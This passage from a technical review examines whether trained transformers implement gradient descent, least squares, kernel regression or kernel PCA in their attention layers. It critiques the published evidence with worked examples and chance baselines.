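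γ can be too large. At γ = 0.125, the larger eigenvalue in this example drops to zero, and later steps cannot use the corresponding direction. Von Oswald's group extracted γ from trained two-layer models and found values of 0.179 for contexts of 10 examples, 0.099 for 25 and 0.029 for 100. The values fall because the eigenvalues of XᵀX grow with the number of examples. For 25 examples, κ became extremely large on many tasks once γ passed about 0.1, just above the trained value of 0.099.

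### What training found

Von Oswald's group first trained a single linear layer on noise-free contexts of 10 examples in 10 dimensions, with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They compared it with their construction, which used the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 new tasks, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed. They also compared the models' sensitivities, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to x_q, by difference and by cosine similarity. Because the prediction is linear in x_q, the sensitivity is in effect the weight vector that the layer has inferred. After training, both differences were close to zero and the cosine similarity was close to 1.

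Those measures compare only what the layers compute, so the researchers also compared the weights. A layer's output depends on two matrix products, one from queries and keys and one from values and outputs. Multiplying one product by 4 and dividing the other by 4 doesn't change the output. For example, if the two products are the numbers 1 and 1 in the construction and 4 and 0.25 in the trained layer, each pair multiplies to 1, but their averages, 2.5 and 0.625, multiply to about 1.56. After the researchers corrected for this scaling, the trained matrices looked like the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either.

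Plain gradient descent no longer fits models with more layers. A model that applied one layer twice did better than two gradient steps but closely matched GD++ once the researchers had tuned η and γ, and averaging the weights still worked. For a model with five separate layers, they had to tune η and γ for every layer. The predictions then aligned almost perfectly on familiar data, but less well on inputs far outside the training range. Averaging the weights now raised the loss, except with some random seeds. The evidence for the deeper model is therefore mainly that its outputs match a ten-parameter family of algorithms, which is considerably weaker than the evidence for one layer.

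The group also dropped the assumption that each token contains both an input and its label. They trained a two-layer model on alternating inputs and labels, and it matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token, as it would if the layer were copying each label into its input's token. They could train this model only with softmax in the first layer. Copying from the next token requires looking ahead, which attention in language models like GPT cannot do.

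### The best that one linear layer can do

Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that a gradient step was the best update one attention layer could make. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) reports that Ahn and colleagues proved in 2023 that the lowest training loss a linear layer can reach on linear functions corresponds to one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the gradient is multiplied by a matrix to speed up convergence. It also reports that Mahankali and colleagues obtained a similar result.

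The result is easiest to understand by listing what such a layer can compute. Linear attention sums products over the context, and the only totals it can form from the tokens (x_i, y_i) are Σ x_i x_iᵀ, Σ y_i x_i and Σ y_i². Reversing the sign of every label should reverse the prediction, and Σ y_i x_i is the only one of these totals that changes sign. If w and −w are equally likely, the other two can only add error. That leaves predictions of the form

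x_qᵀ A (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i,

in which training can still choose the matrix A. If A is η times the identity, the prediction is that of a plain gradient step from zero. Any other A acts as a preconditioner.

For noise-free labels, a standard normal w and normally distributed inputs with covariance Σ, minimising the expected squared error gives

A = [(1 + 1/n)Σ + (tr Σ/n)I]⁻¹,

where tr Σ is the sum of the input variances. When the d inputs are independent with variance 1, A is n/(n + d + 1) times the identity, and the error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error from always predicting zero. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, as in the experiments by Garg and colleagues, the best learning rate is 0.66 and the error 0.34. Their 12-layer softmax model reached 0.0006, so it must have been doing far more than one such step.

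The preconditioner helps when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If two inputs have variances of 4 and 0.25 and the context is long, A is close to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.25 and 4, and a single step lands near the true weights. But A is fixed after training. If every input in a new context is twice as large as usual, the covariance is four times as large, and the inferred weights are four times too big. Least squares would avoid this error because it uses the new context's covariance.

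These proofs concern the minimum of the loss. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett instead studied the training process in a simplified transformer. Hagiwara (2026) reports in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* that they concluded gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) leads the transformer to learn linear functions in context.

The proofs make von Oswald's comparison weaker evidence for gradient descent in larger models. A well-trained linear layer is almost forced to match a gradient step, so a match is little evidence of what a less restricted model would learn. Von Oswald's test on rescaled inputs also added less than it seems to. Multiplying the inputs by α also multiplies the labels by α, and every term in the layer's output is a product of three token entries, so the output is multiplied by α³ regardless of the weights. Two such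 layers that agree at α = 1 therefore agree at every scale.

The comparison could still have failed, and it did when there were few training tasks. A layer trained on 128 fixed tasks did not align with gradient descent, and near-perfect alignment took more than about 2,000. This is evidence that training finds the best available A when it has enough data, but not about models with softmax, MLPs and many heads, which can represent a much wider range of procedures. Von Oswald's group expected their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

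### Gradient steps through a softmax

When von Oswald and colleagues put the softmax back, a single head could no longer match a gradient step. The weights have to be positive and sum to 1, so even a head that barely distinguishes between keys returns roughly the average label. A second head can remove most of this average. If z_i is the score of example i and ε is small, softmax attention with scores εz_i gives weights of about

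1/n + ε(z_i − z̄)/n,

where z̄ is the average score. Subtracting a head with scores −εz_i cancels the 1/n and leaves weights proportional to z_i − z̄. The trained two-head layers had learned this kind of cancellation, and they aligned with gradient descent much better than one head did. They still fell short of its accuracy.

One possible reason, based on the algebra, is that a gradient step weights the labels by z_i, whereas the two heads weight them by z_i − z̄. The average score z̄ is near zero when the inputs are centred on zero, as they were in these experiments, but with 10 examples it is rarely exactly zero. The difference is large in the small example, where both inputs are positive. The scores are 3 and 6, so Σ y_i z_i is 30 but Σ y_i(z_i − z̄) is 3.

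Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, instead looked for an algorithm that suits unmodified softmax attention. They worked on classification, which is closer to next-word prediction than regression is. For each context, they drew five random points on a sphere to represent five classes, then labeled each of 100 examples with the class of its nearest point. The model, a single attention head with no MLP, saw the examples and their classes but not the five points.

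The gradient step is now for the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct class a low probability. Starting from zero, all classes are equally likely. One step in the feature space of a kernel k gives class c the score

(η/n) Σ_{i in class c} k(x_i, x_q),

plus an amount that is the same for every class and cancels when a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With the plain product x_i·x_q as the kernel, linear attention can compute this score. Softmax attention on inputs of unit length uses a Gaussian kernel, as in the previous section, but it also divides by the sum of the weights. Its score for class c is

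c_η Σ_{i in class c} k(x_i, x_q) / Σ_i k(x_i, x_q),

where c_η is a constant. This equals the gradient step if the learning rate η is c_η n/Σ_i k(x_i, x_q). Dragutinović and colleagues call this a context-adaptive learning rate, because it is lower when many examples lie close to the query.

Suppose the kernel values near one query add up to 6 for class A and 3 for class B, the only two classes. Near another query, in a sparser region, they add up to 0.6 and 0.3. With η/n fixed at 1, the probability of class A is 95% for the first query and 57% for the second, although the neighbours are split two to one in both cases. With the adaptive rate and c_η = 3, the probability is 73% for both queries.

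The trained softmax layer closely matched this procedure in five dimensions. The researchers used the same three alignment measures as von Oswald's group, and also compared the loss, the probability of the correct class and the entropy (how spread out the predicted probabilities are) on 512 individual contexts. In two dimensions, the attention was so sharp that they could not compute the sensitivities reliably. In ten, the layer's predictions differed slightly from the procedure's, which they attributed to unfinished training. Some training runs also produced a layer that attends to the examples farthest from the query and rules out their classes.

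They then removed the adaptive learning rate and the learned bandwidth one at a time. An ordinary kernel gradient step with a fixed learning rate and a well-chosen bandwidth was about as accurate as the softmax layer, but its loss was higher because its predictions were underconfident on easy contexts. A softmax layer with its bandwidth fixed at 1 kept the adaptive rate but did much worse. Most of the softmax layer's advantage over linear attention therefore comes from learning the bandwidth, as we would expect from Collins and colleagues' analysis of regression.

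This is gradient descent in a somewhat loose sense, because each query has its own learning rate, whereas an ordinary gradient step produces one function that applies to any query. The ratio in the softmax layer's score is also exactly the Nadaraya-Watson estimate of the class label. For this layer, "one adaptive step of kernel gradient descent" and "kernel regression followed by a final softmax" therefore describe the same function, and comparing predictions cannot distinguish them.

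### Constructions for least squares

Transformers can also implement methods other than gradient descent. According to Hagiwara's summary, Bai and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can implement least squares, ridge regression and Lasso, and can choose a ridge penalty by checking its error on held-out examples. Dragutinović's group note that the attention in these constructions uses a ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, instead of the softmax used in standard transformers.

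Gradient descent suits attention because it needs only multiplication and addition. Solving a least-squares problem directly also requires division, and Akyürek and colleagues found that layer normalisation can supply it. This step rescales a vector by dividing its entries by their standard deviation. Hagiwara used the idea to build a network with two layers, two heads per layer and four numbers per token that fits a straight line, including an intercept. The least-squares prediction at x_q is

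ȳ + (C/V)(x_q − x̄),

where V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels.

The first layer computes the means x̄ and ȳ and subtracts them from every token. In the second layer, one head computes sC(x_j − x̄) for every token, where s is a tiny number, and the other head writes V and −V into the two remaining coordinates. The standard deviation of the four coordinates is then almost exactly V/√2, because the tiny entries hardly affect it. Dividing by this standard deviation turns the tiny entries into multiples of C/V, and a final multiplication undoes the scaling.

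In the small example, x̄ = 1.5, ȳ = 3, V = 0.25 and C = 0.5. The query's label slot starts at 0, so it holds −3s after the first layer. The second layer subtracts s(C/V)(x_q − x̄) = s × 2 × 1.5 = 3s, which leaves −6s. Multiplying by −1/s gives 6, the correct answer, without any iteration.

Hagiwara trained ten networks of this size on contexts of 50 noisy examples. He trained them to predict the least-squares prediction rather than the label, and penalised some of the weights to encourage simple solutions. If a network divides by V as in the construction, 1/V should correlate strongly with 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation that layer normalisation divides by at the query position. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two of the ten networks, and it was 0.51 in the most accurate one. In the network that Hagiwara examined most closely, a single coordinate of the query token matched the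 least-squares prediction, apart from the sign, with a correlation of 0.99, but the full output was even closer to that prediction. He concluded that the network has a further mechanism that corrects the approximation.

The construction counted the query as an extra example when computing the means, which may have caused some of the error and is harmless only in long contexts. In the follow-up, Hagiwara masked the query and trained ten more networks. The most accurate now had a correlation of 0.97 and a mean squared difference of 0.000058 from least squares. But another network had a mean squared difference of 0.000090 with a correlation of only 0.46, so dividing by V in this way is apparently not the only way to get a good answer.

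Hagiwara fitted the best network's output with ten quantities, including the three terms of the least-squares formula. Those three had coefficients of 1.00, 1.00 and −1.00, and the others were close to zero, so the output matched the formula very closely. Inside the network, the query token supplied the slope and the context tokens supplied most of the intercept. Both contributions also contained terms missing from the formula, such as ȳ/V with coefficients of 0.72 and −0.72, which cancelled in the sum. Hagiwara attributes this difference from the construction to the many sets of weights that compute the same function. That is plausible, but a claim that the network runs the constructed steps would have to account for the extra terms.

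### Weights for one dataset and weights for all

Tan and Zhao (2026) prove in *Ordinary Least Squares Is a Special Case of Transformer* that, for any dataset, a single linear attention layer with an output matrix can reproduce the least-squares predictions exactly, using weights computed from that dataset. The query, key and value matrices all equal a matrix L with LLᵀ = (XᵀX/n)⁻¹, and the output matrix is P = LᵀXᵀy/n.

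The product LP is the least-squares solution, so the weights already contain the answer before the network runs. The attention part multiplies by LᵀXᵀXL/n, which is the identity matrix. In the small example, L = 0.632 and P = 3.162, so LP = 2, the slope of the line. If the labels are tripled, the network still predicts 2x, because its only input is X.

In-context learning needs one set of weights that works for every context. Von Oswald's and Hagiwara's constructions provide this, but Tan and Zhao's proof gives a different set of weights for each dataset. Their training experiment has the same limitation. They generated 500 points from y = 2x plus a little noise, reduced the whole network to a single trainable number L, fixed the formula for P in terms of L and the labels, and found that L converged to its theoretical value. For new contexts, Tan and Zhao keep the trained L and use the new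 labels. The resulting formula is a preconditioned gradient step with A = LLᵀ, which they show goes wrong when the covariance of the inputs changes.

A construction that works for every context shows that a network of that size is large enough to run the algorithm, but a smaller one might also be enough. The lack of a known construction therefore doesn't rule an algorithm out. That requires an impossibility proof, like Wu and Cao's for three-neighbour voting in one pass. Hagiwara found that four gradient steps would be about as accurate as his best network. He doubted that two layers could run them, since his own construction needs three layers for two steps, but a more compact construction may exist.

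## Checking the kernel PCA claim against trained weights

In *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, Teo and Nguyen (2024) derived a formula for the value vectors that would make an ordinary softmax attention head perform kernel PCA on its keys, and argued that trained transformers learn those values. In *A Reproduction Study*, Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025) used the formula to compute these vectors for ten trained vision models and found almost no resemblance to the values the models had learned.

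### From kernel PCA to attention

The derivation starts from the exponential kernel K(x, y) = exp(x·y/√m), where m is again the length of the key vectors. This kernel is a dot product ψ(x)·ψ(y) between feature vectors in an infinite-dimensional space. Teo and Nguyen divide each feature vector by a number that depends on the head's keys k_1, …, k_n:

φ(x) = ψ(x)/g(x), with g(x) = Σ_j K(x, k_j).

For a query q, g(q) is the denominator of the softmax.

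They then run kernel PCA on the keys, which means finding the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the φ(k_j). With φ̄ as the mean of the φ(k_j), each eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is a combination of the centred keys, u = Σ_j a_j (φ(k_j) − φ̄). The coefficients a_j form an eigenvector of the centred Gram matrix, M, which contains the dot products between the centred keys. Projecting a query onto u gives

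φ(q)·u = Σ_j [K(q, k_j)/g(q)] × (a_j − ā)/g(k_j),

where ā is the mean of the coefficients. The expression in square brackets is the softmax attention weight. So if the value at token j is

v_j = (a_j − ā)/g(k_j),

the head's output is the query's projection onto a principal component of the keys. Value vectors with 64 coordinates would use 64 components, one per coordinate.

For two one-dimensional keys at 0 and 1, with m = 1, g is 2 at the first key and 3.72 at the second. The formula then gives values of 1.19 and −0.64. A query at 0 weights the keys equally, so the head returns 0.27, which equals the length of the query's projection onto u.

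### The clause that frees the values

The algebra is correct, but the theorem ends by relaxing its condition on the values, allowing the head to learn them from data as v_j = W_V x_j, where x_j is the token's vector in the residual stream. Without that condition, only the formula for softmax attention remains, and every softmax head satisfies it. The outputs are projections onto principal components only if the trained values match those the condition specifies, so that match is the only part of the claim to test empirically.

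Even before checking any weights, we have reason to doubt a match, because the value that the formula assigns to one token depends on all the keys. If the second key in the example moves from 1 to 2, the first token's value has to change from 1.19 to 1.00, even though the first token is unchanged. In a model's first layer, x_j depends only on token j and its position, so the head cannot make this adjustment. Deeper layers could make it to some extent, because x_j there contains information about other tokens, but a single matrix W_V would still have to produce the eigenvectors of a different Gram matrix for every input.

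### The original evidence

Teo and Nguyen tested the claim on ViT-tiny, a small vision transformer that they trained to classify ImageNet photographs. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. ViT-tiny has 12 layers with three heads each, and its value vectors have 64 coordinates.

PCA chooses the axes that minimise the average squared distance between the data points and their projections. Teo and Nguyen therefore tracked the quantity

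(1/n) Σ_i (‖φ(q_i)‖² − ‖h_i‖²)

during training, where h_i is the head's output for query q_i. Averaged over heads and layers, it fell, and they concluded that the layers were learning kernel PCA. By Pythagoras' theorem, this quantity is the projection error if the outputs h_i are projections onto perpendicular axes of unit length. If they aren't, it is just a difference between two unrelated lengths, so the measurement assumes much of what it was meant to show.

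They also worked backwards from the trained values to the coefficients. If v contains one coordinate of the values at all n tokens, and G is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/g(k_j), their estimate is

â = (I − J)⁻¹ G⁻¹ v,

where J again has 1/n in every entry. If â is an eigenvector of M, then Mâ is a multiple of â, and dividing each entry of Mâ by the matching entry of nâ gives the same number every time. Teo and Nguyen found that these ratios differed by almost nothing. For comparison, they reported eigenvalues with a maximum of 648.46, a mean of 40.07, a median of 17.73 and a minimum of 4.65.

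Finally, Teo and Nguyen rearranged the value formula into a new layer, Scaled Attention, which did better than softmax attention over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training images). They counted this as further evidence that ordinary attention approximates kernel PCA. But a gain from changing the architecture is weak evidence about what the unchanged architecture learns, especially as both versions of the new layer had extra trainable parameters. They did not prove that training leads to the predicted values, and left that for future work.

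### Three checks that follow from the algebra

The checks below are derivations from the published formulas, not experimental results.

The first concerns the matrix I − J, which subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries. It turns both (1, 2) and (11, 12) into (−0.5, 0.5), so the original vector can't be recovered from the result. The matrix is therefore singular, and the inverse in the estimate of â does not exist, as Sarıtaş and Yıldız also noticed. Because of rounding errors, software may still return an "inverse" with enormous entries, which adds nearly the same huge number to every entry of â. This could explain the near-constant ratios, depending on how Teo and Nguyen did the computation. M sends any constant vector to zero, so Mâ would stay moderate in size while the entries of â were huge, and every ratio would be close to zero whatever the head had learned.

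The inversion was also unnecessary. Because M is symmetric and sends constant vectors to zero, the entries of any eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue sum to zero, so ā = 0 and the formula reduces to a_j = g(k_j) v_j. To test a trained head, one can multiply each value by g(k_j) and check whether M maps the resulting vector to a multiple of itself. This works for any eigenvector the head uses, regardless of sign and scale. The test needs a comparison with unrelated vectors, because if all the non-zero eigenvalues of M were similar, almost any vector with entries summing to zero would come close to passing.

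The second check is that the g-weighted sum of the values must be zero:

Σ_j g(k_j) v_j = Σ_j (a_j − ā) = 0.

In the example, 2 × 1.19 and 3.72 × (−0.64) cancel. Since g is always positive, every coordinate of the values must be positive at some tokens and negative at others. A head with values of 10 and 4 at these two keys would fail, because the sum would be 34.9. However, Teo and Nguyen centre the keys but not the query. If they also centred the query, as kernel PCA normally does with new points, every value would shift by the same constant, and a suitable constant can always make the sum zero. A head that fails this check therefore contradicts the published formula, but not every version of the kernel PCA account.

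The third check uses the fact that an orthogonal projection is never longer than the original vector. If a head projects queries onto perpendicular unit axes, then ‖h_i‖² ≤ ‖φ(q_i)‖² must hold for every query. In the example, the query at 0 passes, since ‖h_i‖² is 0.075 and ‖φ(q_i)‖² is 0.25.

### Comparing trained values with the formula

Sarıtaş and Yıldız examined four sizes of ViT and six versions of DeiT, a closely related family of vision transformers. For 100 random ImageNet images, they computed the values the formula predicts at every head, using as many leading eigenvectors as each value vector has coordinates. An image gives 197 tokens (196 patches and one extra token for classification), so each comparison in these models is between two matrices with 197 rows and 64 columns.

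Sarıtaş and Yıldız first tested whether the matrices agreed entry by entry, to within about 0.001. They ran 114,000 such tests, across 1,140 heads and 100 images, and none passed. But a head that did carry out kernel PCA would almost certainly fail as well. If u is a principal component, so is −u, and the order of the components is also arbitrary. The scale may differ too. For u to have unit length, its coefficient vector must have length 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue of M. If λ = 0.0001, that length is 100, whereas standard software returns coefficient vectors of length 1. They do not state which scale they used, though they acknowledge that the test may be too strict.

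The other measures are less strict. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the columns. The direct version compares each learned column with the predicted column in the same position. The matched version first pairs the columns one to one to maximize total similarity. If the learned columns are the predicted ones in a different order, direct comparison may give values near zero, but matching gives 1.

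Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the matrices as wholes. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It measures whether the same pairs of tokens are similar in both matrices. It equals 1 if one matrix is a rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, so the order and signs of the columns don't matter. Kernel CKA does the same with a kernel in place of the dot product. Sarıtaş and Yıldız also applied all four measures to nine language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, with text from Wikipedia.

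| Measure (1 is a perfect match) | Ten vision models | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Highest direct cosine | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Highest matched cosine | 0.29 to 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| Linear CKA | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Kernel CKA | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.28 to 0.45 |

If the trained values followed the formula, the matched cosines would be close to 1. The highest in the vision models was 0.32, so their values do not follow the formula, at least for the leading eigenvectors. The abstract's limit of 0.32 does not apply to the language models, where a small model, MiniLM, reached 0.57.

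### How much similarity would chance produce?

To judge whether 0.32 or 0.57 indicates partial alignment, we need to know what unrelated matrices would score, and Sarıtaş and Yıldız don't report this.

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.071 for 197 tokens. The cosine between a single pair of random columns would therefore rarely exceed 0.15, but the reported figures are maxima, and the largest of many random cosines can be well above zero.

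| Random columns with 197 entries | Typical highest cosine |
|---|---|
| 64 pairs (one head, direct comparison) | 0.17 |
| 64 × 64 pairs (one head, all possible matches) | 0.25 |
| All possible matches in 36 heads on 100 images | 0.37 |

The direct cosines of 0.09 to 0.15 are no higher than chance. The matched cosines of 0.29 to 0.32 are maxima, but the paper does not specify what the maximum was taken over. If it was taken within each head and then averaged over heads and images, these values are slightly above what random columns would give, but if it was taken over the whole model, they are below.

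Shorter inputs raise the baseline. With 50 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.14, and the best match between two random sets of 64 columns is typically about 0.49. Sarıtaş and Yıldız do not report how long their texts were, so MiniLM's 0.57 might be only a little above chance.

Linear CKA also gives unrelated matrices a score above zero. Two independent matrices of random normal numbers, each with 197 rows and 64 columns, would score about 64/(197 + 64) = 0.25, which is higher than any of the trained models. But real value matrices often vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the expected score. If the values varied along only one direction, a random set of 64 perpendicular columns would score about 0.04. The observed range of 0.05 to 0.11 lies between these two baselines, so it is no evidence of alignment.

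A better baseline would keep the structure of the real data by comparing each head's values with the formula's predictions for a different image or head, using the same matching procedure. If the scores stayed the same, the similarity would not depend on that head's own keys. This kind of baseline would also be better for any other comparison between trained weights and a theoretical prediction, particularly one that follows a search over orders, signs or scales.

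### The projection error and the eigenvalues

Sarıtaş and Yıldız reproduced the falling projection error using Teo and Nguyen's code. They found that Teo and Nguyen had published a plot of the error's logarithm without saying so. The code also omitted a scaling factor from the calculation of φ(q_i), which left values as large as e³⁵, or about 10¹⁵, even after 300 epochs.

They corrected the scaling and trained ViT-tiny and the smallest DeiT again. Throughout training, ‖φ(q_i)‖² was around 0.001, while ‖h_i‖² was about a thousand times larger. So on average the outputs fail the third check by a wide margin. Teo and Nguyen's expression would be negative here, which is impossible for an average squared distance, so Sarıtaş and Yıldız plotted the absolute difference instead.

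This difference still fell during training, but only because the outputs became smaller. Suppose ‖φ(q_i)‖² stays at 0.001 while ‖h_i‖² drops from 5 to 1. The "error" falls from 4.999 to 0.999, although nothing has moved towards a principal component. A head that output only zeros would have an even lower error of 0.001. The two lengths were similar in some deeper layers of pretrained models, so the third check alone may not rule out the claim for every layer. The claim could also hold if each component were allowed an arbitrary scale, but the projection error would then no longer be evidence for it.

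The eigenvalues differ even more. Averaged over heads and layers, Sarıtaş and Yıldız's values range from about 0.000015 to 0.000325 across the ten models, while Teo and Nguyen reported 4.65 to 648.46. Sarıtaş and Yıldız could not find code for the original figures.

The original figures cannot be eigenvalues of M. The sum g(k_j) includes the term K(k_j, k_j), which is at least 1, so the squared length of φ(k_j), which is K(k_j, k_j)/g(k_j)², is at most 1. With 197 tokens, the squared lengths add up to at most 197, and centring the features can only reduce that total. M's eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to the centred total, so none of them can be 648.46. 64 of them cannot average 40.07 either, because they would add up to 2,564. The eigenvalues should be very small. If the kernel values average about 1, g is about 197, and dividing by g² multiplies every entry of the Gram matrix by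 roughly 0.000026.

Small eigenvalues also undermine the evidence from the near-constant ratios. Sarıtaş and Yıldız took the true eigenvectors, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry, and made the resulting vectors perpendicular again. A typical entry of a unit vector with 197 entries is only about 0.07, so the noise was typically larger than the original values. The ratios for these scrambled vectors still differed by only about 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻¹¹ for the true eigenvectors. Both differences look like zero on a plot, but dividing them by the size of the ratios clearly separated the two cases.

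### How far the refutation goes

The reproduction also has weaknesses. For some models, the eigenvalue calculation was numerically unstable, so Sarıtaş and Yıldız standardised the keys first. They describe the effect as negligible, but in one model standardising cut the largest eigenvalue to about a fifth. Even without standardisation, the highest figure they reported was 0.0013, far below 648. They also state that M is typically invertible, but it never is, because it sends constant vectors to zero. This error doesn't affect their conclusion, since kernel PCA uses only the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues.

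A more serious gap is that they compared the trained values only with the leading eigenvectors, so a head that used other components would have scored poorly on every measure. They considered working backwards from the values to the coefficients, as Teo and Nguyen had done, but gave up because I − J has no inverse. Multiplying the values by g(k_j) avoids that problem and would close the gap.

These weaknesses leave open some looser relation between values and keys, but they don't restore the original claim, because the trained values do not match the published formula with leading components and none of the original evidence holds up. Sarıtaş and Yıldız limit their conclusion to this account. They do not dispute the usefulness of the robust attention method that Teo and Nguyen built on it, or rule out that attention performs some other kind of projection. The last listed revision of Teo and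 Nguyen's preprint is from October 2024, before the reproduction appeared, and Teo and Nguyen do not seem to have published a reply.

### Transformers trained to find principal components

ViT-tiny was trained to classify photographs, and nothing in that training rewarded it for finding principal components. Attention can learn to do PCA when the training objective rewards it. Sarıtaş and Yıldız point to a related method from 2023, in which Chen and colleagues connected attention with the singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA that can handle different maps for queries and keys. Chen's group added a term to the training loss that pushes the layer towards the decomposition. Without that term, the correspondence shows only that attention can be written in that form.

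Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026), in *Attention-based PCA*, trained a simplified softmax head to reconstruct each token from all the tokens in its input. They drew the tokens from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and fixed the value matrix as the identity. The head learns only a vector r, and its score for a query token z and a key token k is c(r·z)(r·k), where c is a constant. For infinitely long inputs, the head's output becomes cΣr(r·z). They proved that gradient flow takes r to ±u₁/√(cσ₁) from almost any starting point, where u₁ is the leading eigenvector of Σ and σ₁ is its eigenvalue. The output is then u₁(u₁·z), the projection of z onto the first principal component. Long finite inputs give nearly the same result.

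This is ordinary PCA rather than kernel PCA, and the component is in the query-key weights, not the values. The component comes from the training distribution, so the head would keep using u₁ on data with a different leading direction. Maulen-Soto and Boyer also analysed inputs whose covariance varies at random around a common direction, and found that the head recovers that direction.

Other transformers compute the principal components of whatever data they receive. *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (2025) describes models that performed PCA with high accuracy after being trained with the correct leading eigenvectors as labels. Many eigenvector algorithms would produce the same outputs, so this accuracy doesn't show which algorithm the models learned.

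Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, were able to identify the steps. Their network applies the same linear attention layer L times. It receives a data matrix X, whose columns are the data points, and a random unit vector a, and it has to output a leading eigenvector of XXᵀ. The loss depends only on the final output. They proved that throughout training each layer computes

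a ← (a + s XXᵀa), divided by its length,

where s is a single number that grows without limit. As s grows, the first term stops mattering, and each layer multiplies a by XXᵀ and rescales it. This is the power method, a classical algorithm for finding the leading eigenvector. If the two largest eigenvalues are 3 and 1, every step triples the leading component relative to the second. With s = 1, the eigenvalues of I + XXᵀ are 4 and 2, so a step would only double it.

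The theorem assumes data with no preferred direction and starting weights that already have part of the final structure. Together, these assumptions keep the layer in the form above throughout training, so gradient descent only has to determine s. This is narrower than Wu and colleagues' interpretation, which is that gradient descent selects the power method from many ways of predicting a principal component. Within that setting, the result covers the intermediate steps as well as the output, since after ℓ layers the network has computed the same vector as the power method after ℓ iterations. The rescaling comes from layer normalisation, and Wu and colleagues proved that a version without it cannot learn the method exactly, even when each layer is trained on the correct intermediate vector.

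## Choosing inputs on which candidate algorithms disagree

The kernel PCA account specifies a head's value vectors, so researchers could check it against trained weights. Many accounts of in-context regression specify only the model's predictions. Testing those predictions is informative only on inputs where the candidate algorithms disagree. Suppose a context has label 1 at x = 1 and label 2 at x = 2, and the fit has no intercept.

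| Candidate algorithm | Prediction at x_q = 3 | Prediction at x_q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ridge regression (λ = 1) | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| One gradient step (η = 0.2) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Nadaraya-Watson (bandwidth 1) | 1.82 | 1.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2 | 1 or 2 (a tie) |

The five candidate algorithms all make different predictions for the query at 3. At 1.5, halfway between the examples, least squares and Nadaraya-Watson make the same prediction, so no test there can distinguish them.

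Separating some pairs of candidates requires changing the context. A gradient step with η = 1/3 gives w = 5/6 on this context, the same as ridge regression, so the two agree at every query. If all the inputs and labels in the context double, ridge regression predicts 2.86 at x_q = 3 and the gradient step predicts 10. Anyone who tunes η, λ or a bandwidth to fit a model should therefore test the result on contexts of a different kind from those used for tuning.

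### Which estimator fits best

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a trained transformer with standard estimators. They used noise-free linear functions in eight dimensions, and their most accurate model had 16 layers. They measured the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and each estimator's. They also gave the model many queries with the same context, fitted a linear function to its answers, and compared the fitted weights with those of each estimator.

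By both measures, the model was closest to least squares. The squared difference, divided by the number of dimensions, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One gradient step, one pass of gradient descent through the examples and ridge regression with a fixed penalty all matched the model less closely, and nearest-neighbour averaging was especially poor. With fewer than eight examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the context perfectly, and the model's predictions agreed with those of the shortest one. This is quite a demanding test, because many methods that fit the examples perfectly would have chosen a different vector.

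The group then added label noise of variance σ² and drew the true weights with variance τ², which makes the optimal ridge penalty λ = σ²/τ². In the small example, this penalty gives a prediction of 2.5 if both variances are 1, and 2.86 if σ² stays at 1 and τ² is 4. For every combination of variances they tried, ridge regression fitted the transformer best when it used the optimal penalty.

These matches are less informative than they look, because any sufficiently flexible model that trains well will make nearly optimal predictions. Researchers have given proposed kernel ridge solvers a harder test by changing the noise level after training.

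Small models can't reach the optimum, so their errors are better evidence of which method they use. On noise-free data, Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, models with two to four layers to ridge regression, and models with eight or more to least squares. Width had a similar effect. Models came close to ridge regression once their residual-stream vectors had 16 coordinates for eight-dimensional problems, or 32 for 16-dimensional ones. The paper's construction for ridge regression needs a number of coordinates that grows as the square of the problem's dimension, so the trained models must have used their coordinates more efficiently.

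Which algorithm is closest depends on which ones are on the list, though. The group noted that even the one-layer models did not match a gradient step well in absolute terms. The list also contained no method that takes several full gradient steps. A few steps from zero, like ridge regression, leave the weights too small, mostly in the directions where the inputs vary least. In the small example, two steps with η = 0.237 give exactly the ridge answer. A four-layer model that took one gradient step per layer might therefore have counted as a ridge model.

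### How many tasks the model trained on

Garg's and Akyürek's groups drew a new weight vector for every training sequence. If a model sees only a limited number of vectors, it has another option, which is to work out which of them produced the context. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested for this by training transformers on fixed sets of M weight vectors, or tasks. The estimator with the lowest possible training loss is then a weighted average of those vectors,

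ŵ = Σ_m p_m w_m, with p_m ∝ exp(−Σ_i (y_i − w_m·x_i)²/2σ²).

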